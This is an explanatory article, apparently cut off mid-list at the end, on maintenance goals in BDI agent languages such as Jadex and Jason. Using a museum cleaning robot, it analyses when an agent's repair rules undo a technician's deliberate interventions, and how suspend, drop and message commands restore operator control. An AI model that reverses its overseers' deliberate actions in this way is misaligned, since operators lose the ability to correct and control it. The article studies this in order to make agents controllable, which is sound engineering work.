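# Maintenance goals in agent languages and the undoing of operator interventions

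## What a maintenance goal is and how an operator can break its condition

A maintenance goal is a standing instruction to a software agent to keep some condition true, such as a battery staying above a set level, a building staying clean, or a Mars rover staying within radio range of its lander. The agent monitors the condition, acts when it fails or is about to fail, then resumes monitoring. Programmers have had such goals since the 1990s, mostly in languages that organise a program around beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). These goals are useful because nobody has to supervise the repair. But an operator is usually in charge of the agent and may have a good reason to break the condition on purpose. Whether the agent then undoes the operator's work depends on details of the language: which data the repair rule reads, when the rule runs, and which commands act on the goal itself.

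### The BDI cycle

Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, trace the model to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described people as planning agents. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires, which most agent languages call goals, are the states it should bring about. Intentions are the goals it has committed to, and in a running program they amount to the plans it is carrying out. These psychological terms refer to data structures. A belief, for example, is an entry such as "charge: 64%".

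A BDI program runs in a loop. For AgentSpeak(L), one of the most widely used BDI languages, Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, divide the loop into sensing, deliberating and acting. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, write out a version of it as pseudocode. In outline it goes like this:

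1. Percepts update beliefs. The program collects what its sensors currently report, adds any report that it does not yet hold as a belief, and deletes any belief that the sensors no longer support.
2. Changes raise events. Every addition or deletion puts an event in a queue. A reading that stays the same raises none.
3. Events select plans. The program takes one event and looks for plans whose trigger matches it. Each plan also has a guard, a test on the current beliefs, and the program picks a plan whose guard holds.
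4. The chosen plan becomes an intention. Several intentions can be under way at once. The program advances one of them by a step and starts the loop again.

When a robot's charge reading falls from 20% to 19%, the program deletes the old reading, adds the new one and raises an event for each change. The robot then sets off because the new reading matches a plan with the trigger "new charge reading", the guard "below 20%" and the body "go to the charger".

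The contents of an event matter a good deal for operators. In the pseudocode of Bordini and colleagues, an event pairs a change with the intention that gave rise to it. The intention slot is empty for everything that arrives through the sensors, including the effects of the agent's own actions. An event can therefore record the agent's own plans, but not who or what changed the world. Baiardi and colleagues treat this as normal practice. They note that plenty of changes happen independently of the agent, and that for programming purposes it is enough to model how the agent perceives them. In their example of temperature, the agent needs a thermometer reading, but the program can leave out the source of the heat.

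### Achievement goals and maintenance goals

An achievement goal is a goal to bring about a state once, such as getting a particular piece of litter into a bin. The agent drops the goal when the litter is in the bin or the attempt has become hopeless. The agent keeps a maintenance goal, such as holding the battery at or above 20%, even after each time it restores the condition.

Harland, Morley and colleagues (2013), in *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents*, give the fullest definition. They write a maintenance goal as

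maintain(κ, C, R, P, S, F)

where C is the maintenance condition. The context condition κ must hold for the agent to pursue the goal at all. R is the recovery goal, which the agent adopts to make C true again, and P is the preventive goal, which it adopts to stop a violation that it predicts. S and F are success and failure conditions that end the whole arrangement, and S may be a condition that never comes true, in which case the goal has no natural end. Both R and P are achievement goals. The maintenance goal therefore does no work itself: it monitors C and launches an ordinary goal when the need arises.

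R and P correspond to two styles of maintenance. Let B stand for the agent's beliefs.

- Reactive maintenance starts when B entails that C is false. The gauge reads 19%, and the robot goes to charge.
- Proactive maintenance starts while C is still true, when a prediction based on B shows that C will become false. The gauge reads 25%, the next patrol will use 10%, and the robot charges before setting out.

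The choice of style affects where a programmer should set the threshold. In *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) point out that an agent that can reliably forecast its own consumption can use a condition as lax as "charge above zero". Without forecasts, the condition has to be more conservative. They suggest a minimum such as 20%, which still lets a robot reach a charging point from wherever it is when the charge drops that low. The 20% is a safety margin for that trip, and an operator who wants the battery empty has to run the robot through it.

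Both styles check C against the robot's beliefs, B, rather than the battery's actual charge. If the gauge sticks at 60% while the battery drains, B still entails C once C has become false, and the robot keeps sweeping. If the gauge sends nothing, B may entail neither C nor its negation. Under a literal reading of the reactive definition, the robot does not start a repair in that case either.

Temporal logic, which describes how things stand over a whole run of a system, gives a more compact version. In *Goals in Agent Systems*, van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) write the strict form of a maintenance goal for a condition φ as □φ, "φ holds at every moment". They write the reactive form, in which the agent restores φ after it fails, as □(¬φ → ◇φ), meaning that whenever φ is false, it is true at some later moment. This formula specifies neither a cause nor a deadline. A battery that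 goes flat on Monday and gets new cells on Tuesday satisfies it, provided the charge also recovers after every later fall. A robot could stand idle while a technician worked on it and still meet its goal in this sense, so any urgency to repair comes from the implementation.

Agent systems use the word "maintain" differently, and its presence in a program does not guarantee that the program will repair a violated state. Braubach, Pokahr and colleagues (2005) observe in *Goal Representation for BDI Agent Systems* that in the commercial agent system JACK, the keyword for maintaining produces a passive goal that guards a state and disappears when something violates it. Such a goal cannot reverse anyone's intervention, because it no longer exists once the intervention has violated the state. The term "maintenance goal" is best kept for goals that repair a violated state.

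### Edge-triggered and level-triggered repair

Two agents can have the same condition and the same recovery goal and still differ in how persistent they are. The terms for this difference come from hardware, where an edge-triggered system responds to a change and a level-triggered system responds to a state. *Edge vs. Level triggered logic* (Hockin, 2017) explains them with the wire that used to run from a device to a computer's processor. The device signaled a request by changing the voltage on the wire. If the change was a short pulse and the processor failed to detect it, the request was lost. If the device instead held the new voltage until the processor had dealt with the request, the processor could check the wire late and still detect it.

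Software engineers adopted the terms. Kubernetes is a system that runs programs across clusters of machines. In its documentation, *Resources + Controllers Overview* calls a system level-based if it works from the state it observes when it runs, and edge-based if it responds to each event individually.

Applied to maintenance goals, the distinction comes out as follows.

- Edge-triggered repair starts at the moment when the condition changes from true to false. The robot sets off for the charger as the gauge drops below 20%, and if it gets stuck behind a door on the way, the old drop will not send it out again.
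- Level-triggered repair starts whenever the program finds the condition false. The robot checks its gauge, finds 15% and sets off, even if the drop below 20% happened an hour ago.

In the BDI cycle, only changes in beliefs raise events, so the events are edges. But a belief may not match the maintenance condition. If the program stores a single belief, "battery low", that belief appears once, raises one event and gives the repair plan one chance to run. If it stores the raw percentage instead, every lost point creates a new belief and a new event, so the plan gets another chance at 18%, at 17% and so on. Both programs are edge-triggered, but the second will interrupt a technician almost as often as a level-triggered one would, for as long as the percentage keeps changing.

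This choice is independent of whether maintenance is reactive or proactive. A proactive agent can also start a repair once, when it first predicts that the condition will fail, or at every check while that prediction holds.

### The battery test

Using the same case for each language makes it possible to compare them. A museum cleaning robot has a maintenance goal with the condition that its battery stays at or above 20%. A technician is going to replace the cells and wants the battery to run flat first. The robot and its threshold come from a scenario that Braubach and colleagues wrote for their agent system Jadex, but the technician and the interventions are invented for this example. The technician has four options.

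| | What the technician does | What this changes directly | What would count as undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Unplugs the robot and carries it away from the charger, without any message | The world | The robot drives back and charges |
| (b) | Sends the robot a message that the battery is to stay low | Its beliefs | The robot charges all the same |
| (c) | Suspends the goal, which pauses it for later resumption | The goal | The goal resumes before the technician releases it, and the robot charges |
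| (d) | Drops the goal, which discards it at once | The goal | The program adopts the goal afresh, and the robot charges |

Many systems also let an agent abort a goal, which means ending it after some clean-up steps. A robot with a reactive goal acts on it only when its battery is below 20% but not empty, because above 20% it has nothing to repair and with an empty battery it cannot drive.

Under (a), the program receives falling readings and perhaps loses its belief that it is on the charger. A visitor who tripped over the cable would cause much the same readings.

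The effect of option (b) is the hardest to predict. "The battery is to stay low" expresses what ought to be the case, but the maintenance condition refers only to the charge, and the gauge still reads 19%. The message has an effect only if the programmer wrote something that reads it, such as a context condition that switches the goal off while such an order is in force. The agent must also retain the message. Taken literally, the pseudocode of Bordini and colleagues deletes every belief that the current percepts do not support, including this one, since no sensor reports a technician's wishes. A language that keeps messages apart from sensor readings avoids this problem.

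Options (c) and (d) work only if the running program contains a goal to suspend or drop, and often it does not. Bordini and colleagues complain that BDI programmers tend to write a robot's reaction to low charge as a plan with only a trigger and a body. The designer knows that the plan is meant to keep the charge above a threshold, but the program does not represent that purpose. The technician would then have to remove or disable the plan itself, which is a job for a programmer.

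### Why the answer is not obvious

A maintenance goal is useful largely because it applies whatever caused its condition to fail. No designer can list all the ways a battery might run down, but a rule that tests only the charge covers every one of them. The same rule can also lead an agent to undo an operator's deliberate act, so I think it is too quick to conclude from such behavior that the agent is simply badly designed.

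Sometimes the operator is the unforeseen cause. Harland and colleagues take an example from earlier work on Mars rovers, in which somebody on Earth makes a mistake in a sequence of commands that would carry the rover out of communication range of its lander. A maintenance goal triggers, and the rover drives back towards the lander. The goal is useful here because it reverses a human decision. The museum technician's action also triggers a maintenance goal, but that action is deliberate, so reversing it is a nuisance or worse. Neither the charge reading nor the distance to the lander shows whether the operator acted deliberately or by mistake.

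The technician also differs from a faulty cable by having a say over the goal. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues note that agents can take on goals at their owner's request, and the rover described by Harland and colleagues receives its goals from mission control every Martian day. Someone who is allowed to set a condition is presumably also allowed to remove it. Under (a), the technician has that authority but has not used it in any form that the program reads.

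The program has only a falling battery reading, which is not enough to determine whether someone unplugged the robot on purpose. A colleague who saw the technician carry the robot off would not plug it back in, because the colleague recognises the technician and can guess the purpose. If the program treated every unplugging as an order to stop charging, a visitor who tripped over the cable would permanently disable the robot's charging.

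## Jadex: a goal that returns to waiting after each repair

Jadex is a framework for programming BDI agents in Java. The University of Hamburg researchers who built it wanted goals to exist as objects in the running program. Braubach and colleagues found that other platforms of the time, such as JACK and Jason, had no explicit goals, only events that triggered plans. In Jason, programmers build the same robot out of plan patterns. A Jadex goal has a state that the program can look up and change, so the outcome of the battery test is fairly easy to trace by checking whether each of the technician's actions changes the state of the battery goal.

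The robot comes from a scenario that Braubach and colleagues call the cleaner world, in which a group of robots looks after a building such as a museum. By day they pick up litter and carry it to a bin, and by night they patrol on varying routes and report anything suspicious. They also have to keep themselves in working order, greet people nearby and avoid running into them. Each robot starts with goals to patrol, to look for waste and to keep its battery charged, and the battery goal has the highest priority. The robot adds a goal to clean up each piece of litter it finds and drops that goal once it has removed the litter.

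### Four states and no exit

Jadex programmers call a maintenance goal a "maintain goal". While the agent is actively pursuing one, the goal is in one of four states.

- Idle: as far as the robot's beliefs go, the charge is high enough. The program monitors it and runs no plans for this goal.
- In Process: the charge has fallen below 20%. On entering this state the goal object raises an event, and the event selects a plan in the usual way. The plan looks up a charging station, drives the robot there and charges it. If the robot knows of no station, another plan searches the building for one.
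- Unknown: a plan has run, but the program cannot tell whether it worked, perhaps because the gauge has stopped reporting. Once a reading settles the matter, the goal moves to Idle or back to In Process.
- Unmaintainable: the robot believes that the charge is too low, and the program has no plans left to try.

Unlike an achievement goal, the maintain goal of Braubach and colleagues has no final state and returns to Idle after each successful repair. None of its four states stores a count of earlier repairs, so when a technician unplugs the robot for the tenth time, it goes back to the charger just as it did the first time.

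*Chapter 11. Conditions*, from an older Jadex user guide, explains that the program checks a condition whenever one of the beliefs in it changes. A change prompts the check, as in edge-triggered repair, but the program then evaluates the current charge, so a lost reading delays the repair only until the next reading arrives.

### Why charging starts at 20% and stops at 100%

With only the 20% condition, a robot that reached the charger at, say, 17% would stop charging at 20%, because the condition would hold again. It would have to return after a little more cleaning. Braubach and colleagues therefore let the programmer add a target condition. The maintenance condition still determines when a repair starts, but the goal can't return to Idle until the target condition holds. For the battery goal, the target is a charge of 100%.

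A technician who has spent an evening running the battery down from 100% to 19% loses all of that work, because the robot does not stop charging at 20%.

The target condition also widens the range of readings at which the robot heads for the charger. Suppose the technician picks up the robot at 60%. If it was out cleaning, the goal is Idle and won't trigger charging until the gauge falls below 20%. If it was halfway through a recharge, the goal is still In Process, and the program keeps looking for a way to finish. A technician who knew only about the 20% threshold would find the second case puzzling. Jadex's *GoalProcessingRules* (2012), which documents a later version, describes the same arrangement, in which one rule uses the negated maintenance condition to start a repair and another uses the target condition to recognize success.

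### Retry and recur

Two settings control what happens when a plan fails. Suppose the museum has two chargers, the robot has a plan for each, and the technician has switched off the nearer one.

Switching off one charger only makes the robot's trip longer, because the retry flag lets the program try another plan and the robot drives on to the far charger. Retry is on by default, according to the current documentation in Jadex's *Annotation Type Goal*. The program also removes each plan from its list by default after trying it, whether or not the plan worked.

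If the technician has switched off both chargers, the list runs out and the recur flag comes into play. It starts a new round with all the plans back on the list. Braubach and Pokahr, in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, describe the two flags as nested loops. The inner loop works through the available plans. When none is left, the outer loop puts the goal into a state called Paused, their new name for Unmaintainable, and later starts the inner loop again. Processing is finished when

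(¬retry ∨ no plan is available) ∧ ¬recur

With recur on, this formula is false whatever else happens, so running out of plans never ends the goal.

A programmer can choose what ends the pause. A recur delay restarts the search after a fixed time. In a book-trading example, Braubach and Pokahr give a buyer's agent a delay of ten seconds between rounds of negotiation. A recur condition restarts the search when a given belief becomes true, such as "the charger has power". The programmer can also restart it with an explicit call in code. The choice matters to the technician because with a long delay the robot may not move for some time after the power returns, while with the recur condition it sets off as soon as it detects the power.

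The two papers differ on what happens when recur is off. In the earlier one, the goal stays in the Unmaintainable state but remains in force, so if somebody else charges the battery, the goal returns to Idle and monitoring continues. In the later one, the maintain goal fails and ends once all available plans have failed to restore the condition. The 2012 documentation also includes a rule that a maintain goal fails when its last plan has failed.

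The change matters because recur is off by default in the current version. If that version still follows the later paper, a technician who switches off both chargers for an hour, or a visitor who does so by accident, may unintentionally end the battery goal. The robot would then keep cleaning after the power returns, until its battery runs out.

Turning recur on may send the robot to the nearer, dead charger again and again. According to the current documentation, a new round starts after each plan execution, rebuilding the list and restoring the crossed-off plans. Read literally, this means the robot would never reach the second charger, because the program tries plans in a fixed order by default. Under the nested loops of Braubach and Pokahr, however, retry uses up the list before recur starts a new round. A programmer who relies on both flags ought to test which of the two happens.

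### Suspending and dropping the goal

The four states describe only a goal that the agent is actively pursuing. Around them, Braubach and colleagues place a life-cycle that is the same for every type of goal. A goal starts as New, becomes Adopted when the agent takes it on, and is Finished when the agent has dropped or completed it. An adopted goal is in one of three conditions:

- Option: the agent has the goal but is not pursuing it at the moment, usually because something more important is in the way.
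- Active: the agent is pursuing it. For the battery goal, this covers Idle, In Process, Unknown and Unmaintainable.
- Suspended: the goal's context condition is false, so the agent may not pursue it.

Braubach and colleagues compare option, active and suspended goals to the ready, running and blocked processes of an operating system. A suspended goal has to become an option before the agent can make it active, just as a blocked process has to become ready before the scheduler can run it.

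The programmer attaches a context condition to a goal in advance. The patrol goal, for example, has one that is true only at night while the robot is not charging. When the condition turns false, the goal leaves the active state and the program terminates every plan and subgoal running for it, without saving their progress. The plan for cleaning up litter begins by testing whether the robot is already carrying the piece, because the program may have interrupted an earlier attempt after the pickup.

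A drop condition works similarly, but its effect is permanent. When it becomes true, the agent discards the goal. Braubach and colleagues use one to discard a cleanup goal when the litter has disappeared or another piece turns out to be closer.

Most of this design remains in the current documentation. Jadex's *Enum IGoal.GoalLifecycleState* still has the option, active and suspended states, and adds "dropping" before "dropped". In *Class MGoal*, a goal can still have context, drop, maintain, target and recur conditions. A series of Jadex programming exercises still uses the cleaning robot, and one of them teaches the separation of maintain and target conditions.

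The processing states have changed more. Jadex's *Enum IGoal.GoalProcessingState* contains idle, in process, paused, succeeded and failed. "Paused" has replaced Unmaintainable, and Unknown has been removed, so there is no separate state for a robot whose gauge has stopped sending readings.

### The battery test

Under (a), the technician carries the robot away from the charger and sends no message. Once the gauge drops below 20%, the goal moves to In Process, and the robot drives back and charges to 100%. The goal has no field for who or what caused the violation. To treat a technician differently from a loose cable, a programmer would have to record the cause as a belief and test for it in one of the conditions.

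Switching the charger off works better than unplugging the robot, although the result depends on the plan. If the plan parks the robot on the dead charger and waits for current, it never fails. The goal stays In Process, and charging begins when the power returns. If the plan reports a failure, the goal becomes Unmaintainable, and if recur is on, the robot tries again periodically. The default delay between tries is zero, so a programmer who leaves it unchanged could get a robot that shuttles between dead chargers until it stops with the empty battery the technician wanted.

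With a longer delay, the robot may spend the time standing still. A paused goal is still active, so, as Braubach and Pokahr point out, it continues to hold back less important goals that conflict with it. If the programmer has marked patrolling and charging as conflicting, the robot will not patrol during the pause, and the last 20% of its charge will drain slowly.

Under (b), the technician sends a message that the battery is to stay low. This has no effect in the cleaner world, because Braubach and colleagues gave the battery goal a maintenance condition and a target condition, but no context condition that a message could affect.

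The programmer can fix this by adding a belief called "service mode", a plan that sets it when the technician's message arrives, and a context condition that is true only while service mode is off. The message then suspends the goal. If the robot is on its way to the charger, the program terminates the trip, and the technician can run the battery down.

When service mode ends, the goal becomes an option and then, given its high priority, active again. If the charge is 15% at that point, the condition is still violated and the repair can start at once. The museum would want this after a finished job, but if a colleague turns service mode off too early, the robot drives away to recharge a battery that is due for replacement. The context condition doesn't check whether the technician has finished, so somebody has to end the mode at the right time.

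Option (c), suspending the goal directly, is much the same, because in the life-cycle a goal becomes suspended when its context condition is false. In the programming interface, Jadex's *Interface IGoal* declares a method for dropping a goal and several for looking up its state, but none for suspending it. A "suspend" button for the technician would therefore have to change a belief, and it would work only if the programmer had already written the context condition.

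A programmer could also register the technician's wish as what Braubach and Pokahr call an interest goal, which an agent holds without having any plans for it. A football fan's desire for the team to win is an example. The agent cannot bring about the result, but while the goal is active it can keep the agent from working against that result. The programmer could write "the battery runs down to 2%" as an interest goal, rank it above the battery goal and declare that the two conflict. The battery goal would then become an option, and it could become active again once the charge reached 2%. Braubach and Pokahr do not apply the idea to operators, but it has an advantage over service mode because the program would contain the result the technician wants and could use the gauge to detect when it had been reached. A robot at 2% might not make it back to the charger, so this suits only a technician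 who is standing by with new cells.

Under (d), the technician drops the goal, and the robot stops going to the charger. The robot has the battery goal from the start, so the goal returns when the program restarts. This is convenient for the technician, because the robot shuts down when the battery runs flat and has the goal again when it starts up after the cells are changed. But a restart halfway through the job would restore the goal too early.

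Other goals, such as cleanup, come back sooner. The program creates a cleanup goal whenever the robot knows of some waste and is not already cleaning. Suppose a curator has laid out crumpled paper as part of an exhibit and drops the robot's goal of removing it. The program then creates the goal again, because the robot is no longer cleaning and still has the paper on its list of waste. If the programmer had written the battery goal this way, with "charge below 20%" as the condition for creating it, the program could also recreate that goal after someone dropped it.

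### When the technician keeps intervening

So far the technician has acted once. An operator who acts only on the world may have to repeat the intervention, and the result then depends on timing.

Suppose a repair takes three steps: drive to the charger, dock and charge. In each intervention, the technician moves the robot to the far end of the hall and drains its battery to 15%. To keep the arithmetic simple, interventions take no time and the charging step fills the battery. The technician intervenes just before step 1 and then either every two steps or every five.

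| Step | Intervention every two steps | Intervention every five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drives | Drives |
| 2 | Docks, then intervention | Docks |
| 3 | Drives | Charges, condition restored |
| 4 | Docks, then intervention | Idle |
| 5 | Drives | Idle, then intervention |
| 6 | Docks, then intervention | Drives |
| 7 | Drives | Docks |
| 8 | Docks, then intervention | Charges, condition restored |
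| 9 | Drives | Idle |
| 10 | Docks, then intervention | Idle, then intervention |

If the technician intervenes every two steps, the robot never gets as far as charging and the battery stays low. But the technician has to keep intervening, because the battery is full three steps after the last intervention.

With an intervention every five steps, the robot completes every repair, but the battery is full for only two steps out of every five. In general, if a repair takes k steps and the interventions are n steps apart, the condition holds for a fraction (n − k)/n of the time when n is greater than k, and for none of it otherwise. With three-step repairs and an intervention every thirty steps, the fraction is 90%. A technician who needs only a two-step measurement on a weak battery can get it after any intervention, even though the robot completes every repair. k-maintainability is a formal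 guarantee of this type, in which the agent restores the condition if nothing interferes for k steps.

The result for two-step intervals assumes that each intervention destroys all progress. If it set the robot back by only one step, the robot would make two steps of progress by the end of step 2, fall back to one, and complete the third in step 4, just before the next intervention. The result for five-step intervals assumes that the repair begins immediately. If the gauge took two steps to report the low charge, the robot would finish charging just as the technician came back, and the battery would never be full for a whole step.

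Both columns also assume that the program starts again after an interruption, which in Jadex depends on the flags. If a robot has a single charging plan that fails when somebody moves the robot, the two-step column is correct with recur on and no delay. With recur off, the plan fails at the first interruption, the program has no other plan to try, and under the later rules the maintain goal fails too. One intervention during a repair then stops the robot from charging until somebody gives it the goal again. The technician who comes every five steps never interrupts a repair, so the goal returns to Idle each time and the robot keeps recharging.

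## Jason: maintenance built from plan patterns

In Jadex, the battery goal exists as an object even when there is nothing to repair, so a technician can drop it at any time. AgentSpeak has no such object. It has only achievement goals and test goals, and a test goal only checks whether the agent holds a belief. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, note that programmers often think of goals like "maintain P until Q becomes true" but have to improvise them from ordinary plans. They wrote templates, which they call plan patterns, for such goals and left the language unchanged.

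A pre-processor expands each pattern into ordinary plans for Jason, a Java interpreter for an extended version of AgentSpeak. The maintenance pattern still comes with the interpreter, according to Jason's *Interface Directive*. After expansion, the running program contains a few plans and no maintenance goal. An operator can interrupt a repair, but between repairs there is no goal to suspend or drop.

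### The pattern line by line

An AgentSpeak plan has the form `trigger : guard <- body`. The event `+b` means that the agent has gained belief b, and `-b` means that it has lost it. In a plan body, `!g` adopts the goal of achieving g. That adoption raises the event `+!g`, and the event `-!g` follows if a plan for g fails. For a condition g, the maintenance pattern has three lines:

1. `g.` The agent starts out believing g, whether or not g is true.
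2. `-g : true <- !g.` When the agent loses its belief in g, it adopts the goal of achieving g. The guard "true" means that this plan always applies.
3. `F(P)` Here P is the programmer's own set of plans for achieving g, such as driving to the charger. F is a second pattern, which wraps those plans and determines how long the agent persists with them.

Line 1 is needed because only the loss of a belief starts a repair. A robot switched on at 10% without the belief "battery charged" could not lose that belief, so it would never go to the charger. With line 1, the first gauge reading contradicts the belief, so the program removes the belief and runs line 2.

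Hübner and colleagues apply the pattern to the museum robot from Jadex. One extra plan removes `battery_charged` when the battery reading is below 20%, and another adds it at 100%. Together, these plans serve the same purpose as Jadex's maintenance and target conditions. According to Jason's FAQ, removing a belief inside a plan raises an event, so line 2 detects the change. Between the two thresholds, at 60% for example, the robot has the belief if its battery is running down from full but lacks it if the battery is recharging after falling below 20%.

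*Plan Patterns for Declarative Goals in AgentSpeak* (2006), a poster by the same researchers, contains the full expansion for a robot whose F is "blind commitment", the most persistent option. The program has five more plans after lines 1 and 2.

| Plan | Effect |
|---|---|
| `+!battery_charged : battery_charged <- true.` | Does nothing if the battery is already charged |
| `+!battery_charged : energy_station(X,Y) <- go(X,Y); plugin; ?battery_charged.` | Drives to a known charger, plugs in and tests for the belief; the plan fails if the belief is missing |
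| `+battery_charged : true <- .dropGoal(battery_charged,true).` | Ends the repair as a success once the belief returns |
| `-!battery_charged : true <- !battery_charged.` | Adopts the goal again after a failure |
| `+!battery_charged : true <- !battery_charged.` | Adopts the goal again when no other plan applies |

Line 2 is edge-triggered, so it runs once each time the agent loses the belief. The last two plans in the table make the goal persist by renewing it until the belief comes back.

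### Four kinds of commitment

Programmers can replace blind commitment with a pattern that lets the agent give up the goal sooner. Hübner and colleagues offer four, which all end the goal when the agent believes g but differ in what else ends it.

| Commitment | What else ends the goal |
|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing |
| Single-minded | The agent comes to believe a failure condition f, which means that g has become impossible |
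| Relativised | The agent loses its belief in a motivation m, the reason for pursuing g |
| Open-minded | Either of these: f becomes believed or m stops being believed |

In their example, a robot is going to the fridge because its owner has asked for a beer. If the robot learns that the fridge has no beer, the trip is pointless and the goal ends as a failure. Any larger plan that needed the beer fails too, unless it has an alternative. If the owner no longer wants a beer, the goal ends as a success, and a larger plan continues as though the robot had finished the errand.

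Hübner and colleagues consider blind commitment too strong for most goals, but they would normally choose it for maintenance, because the agent should not give up a repair until the condition holds again.

The single trigger in line 2 adds another reason. Suppose a programmer chooses single-minded commitment with the failure condition "no charger has power", and a power cut occurs while the robot is at 15% and looking for a charger. The program ends the repair. When the power returns, the robot still lacks the belief `battery_charged`. At 14% the gauge plan tries to remove the belief again, but there is nothing to remove, so line 2 does not run. The robot could regain the belief only by reaching 100%, and it is no longer trying to charge, so somebody has to plug it in by hand.

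This outcome is an inference from the rules, not a published test result, and it assumes that removing a belief the agent does not hold raises no event. By the same reasoning, any repair that ends early, including one that an operator drops on purpose, does not restart until the agent has believed g and lost it again. Under blind commitment, the robot in the power cut would have kept trying until the charger worked again.

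### The battery test under blind commitment

If the technician unplugs the robot and carries it away, option (a), the charge eventually falls below 20%, the belief `battery_charged` disappears and the robot goes back to charge to 100%. Moving the robot during its trip to the charger can at most make a plan fail, and the failure starts another attempt. If the technician switches off the chargers, the robot keeps trying without pause, because the pattern has no equivalent of Jadex's recur delay. It does not patrol in the meantime, because Hübner and colleagues made `battery_charged` a guard on the patrol plan.

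Under (b), the technician sends a message that the battery is to stay low. The robot stores the message as a belief, but none of its plans use that belief, so the robot charges anyway.

For (c), the programmer can use the built-in command `.suspend(battery_charged)`. According to Jason's *Class suspend*, it halts every intention that is trying to achieve this goal until a plan resumes it. The technician needs some way to call the command, such as a message that triggers a plan containing it. The command works well during a repair. The robot stops, and no second repair starts because the belief has already gone. If the battery is at 60% and falling, there is no repair to halt, and the command does not affect line 2, so the robot still sets off for the charger when the battery drops below 20%.

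Hübner and colleagues use the same command to pause cleaning while the robot charges. Their two plans appear to be reversed, because they suspend cleaning when the battery becomes charged and resume it when the charge is low. A programmer who copies them would need to swap the two conditions.

Dropping the goal, option (d), is more complicated because Jason has several commands for it. Bordini and Hübner, in *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak*, define four of them formally:

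- `.drop_intention(g)` removes every intention that contains a plan for g. No failure event follows.
- `.drop_desire(g)` does the same and also removes a goal that the program has adopted but not yet matched with a plan.
- `.succeed_goal(g)` ends the work on g as though the agent had achieved it.
- `.fail_goal(g)` ends the work on g as though it had failed.

The second command is safer than the first for a "stop charging" button. Line 2 adopts the goal one step before the program selects a plan for it. If the technician presses the button between those steps, `.drop_intention` finds no intention with a plan for charging, and the repair goes ahead.

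After a successful `.drop_desire` at 15%, the robot stays away from the charger and the battery runs flat. The technician fits new cells, the gauge reads 100%, and the program adds the belief `battery_charged` again. The next time the charge falls below 20%, a repair starts as usual. The technician can finish one job without interruption and doesn't have to remember to switch maintenance back on.

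But the same command can strand the robot. If the technician drops a repair at 60%, halfway through a recharge, and then sends the robot back to work, the robot still lacks the belief, so it will not return to the charger when its battery falls past 20%. Restarting the program in the middle of the technician's job would instead send the robot off to charge, because line 1 supplies the belief again and a low reading then removes it.

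The fourth command may restart the repair it is supposed to stop. According to Jason's *Class fail_goal*, it raises the event `-!g`, and blind commitment has a plan that responds by adopting g again. Under Bordini and Hübner's rules, the failure instead passes to the goal whose plan needed g. A repair that starts from a lost belief has no such goal above its first attempt, so the program discards the whole intention.

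This discrepancy also affects single-minded commitment, which Jason's documentation builds from `.fail_goal(g)` and a plan that retries `g` after every failure. If `.fail_goal(g)` does raise `-!g`, that plan would restart the goal the command had just ended. Anyone who wants to rely on either feature should test it first.

### When the technician withdraws a wish

Open-minded commitment looks better suited to an operator. The programmer can set the motivation m to "the technician wants the battery charged", written `wants_charged`, and the failure condition f to "the charger is broken". The expansion then contains one plan that ends the repair when the robot learns the charger is broken and another that ends it when the robot loses the belief `wants_charged`.

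Under option (a), the robot still goes back to the charger, because unplugging it changes its charge but not its belief about what the technician wants. Suspending and dropping also work as they did under blind commitment, since those commands act on the repair directly.

Option (b) can now succeed, if the message removes the belief `wants_charged`. The result depends on when the technician sends it.

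| | Message at 60%, on the way down | Message at 15%, during the trip to the charger |
|---|---|---|
| The robot loses `wants_charged` | The program finds no repair to end | The program ends the repair |
| The charge falls further | Below 20%, line 2 starts a repair | `battery_charged` has already gone, so no repair starts |
| Outcome | The robot charges to 100% | The battery runs flat |

If the technician gives notice early, the robot undoes the intervention, but if the technician waits until the robot is on its way, the battery is left to run empty. This happens because the loss of `wants_charged` is also an edge, so its plan runs only once, at the moment of the loss, and line 2 never checks whether the motivation still holds. The repair that starts below 20% therefore begins after the motivation is gone, and it ends only when the battery is full or the charger is broken. This too follows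 from the rules, but no one has reported testing it.

A programmer can close the gap by putting the motivation into the guard of line 2:

`-battery_charged : wants_charged <- !battery_charged.`

Now the early message works as well. The robot must hold `wants_charged` from the start, or it will never charge at all. It also needs a plan for the case in which the technician changes course at 15% and wants the battery charged after all, because no belief in `battery_charged` is left to lose:

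`+wants_charged : not battery_charged <- !battery_charged.`

Hübner and colleagues count it as an advantage of their approach that programmers can adapt the patterns in this way. But it is hard to see that the change is needed, because "open-minded" suggests an agent that takes account of its motivation throughout, whereas the expanded plans react only when the motivation is lost.

### Percepts and messages

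The technician's wish has to reach the robot as a belief, and Jason records where each belief came from. According to Jason's guide to annotations, the interpreter attaches a source to every belief automatically. There are three kinds:

- `source(percept)` marks what the agent has sensed, as in `battery_level(0.19)[source(percept)]`.
- `source(self)` marks a mental note, which the agent adds while carrying out a plan. The museum robot's `battery_charged` is one of these when the gauge plan adds it at 100%.
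- The name of another agent marks what that agent has told it, as in `wants_charged[source(technician)]`.

The annotation on a percept identifies only the channel through which the information arrived, so the agent can't tell from a low reading and its annotation who unplugged the robot. A message includes its sender's name, which the interpreter copies into the annotation.

Programmers can make plans depend on that name. If a plan's trigger contains an annotation, the plan responds only to events that carry at least that annotation. For the museum robot, a programmer could write:

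`+service_mode[source(technician)] <- .drop_desire(battery_charged).`

The same message from a visitor would not trigger this plan. The programmer would still have to add "not in service mode" to the guard of line 2, for the reason given above.

A guard can also check the sender against the agent's other beliefs. In course material from Mines Saint-Étienne, an agent told that it is happy says hello only if it considers the source sincere. The museum's programmer could instead check whether the sender is on a list of maintenance staff. A new technician would then need a list entry rather than a new plan. Lecture slides from the University of Liverpool describe a function called SocAcc, which runs earlier and can discard a message because of who sent it. If a programmer makes this filter too strict, the technician's message never becomes a belief.

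The type of message matters too. Jason's list of message types includes several that an operator could use:

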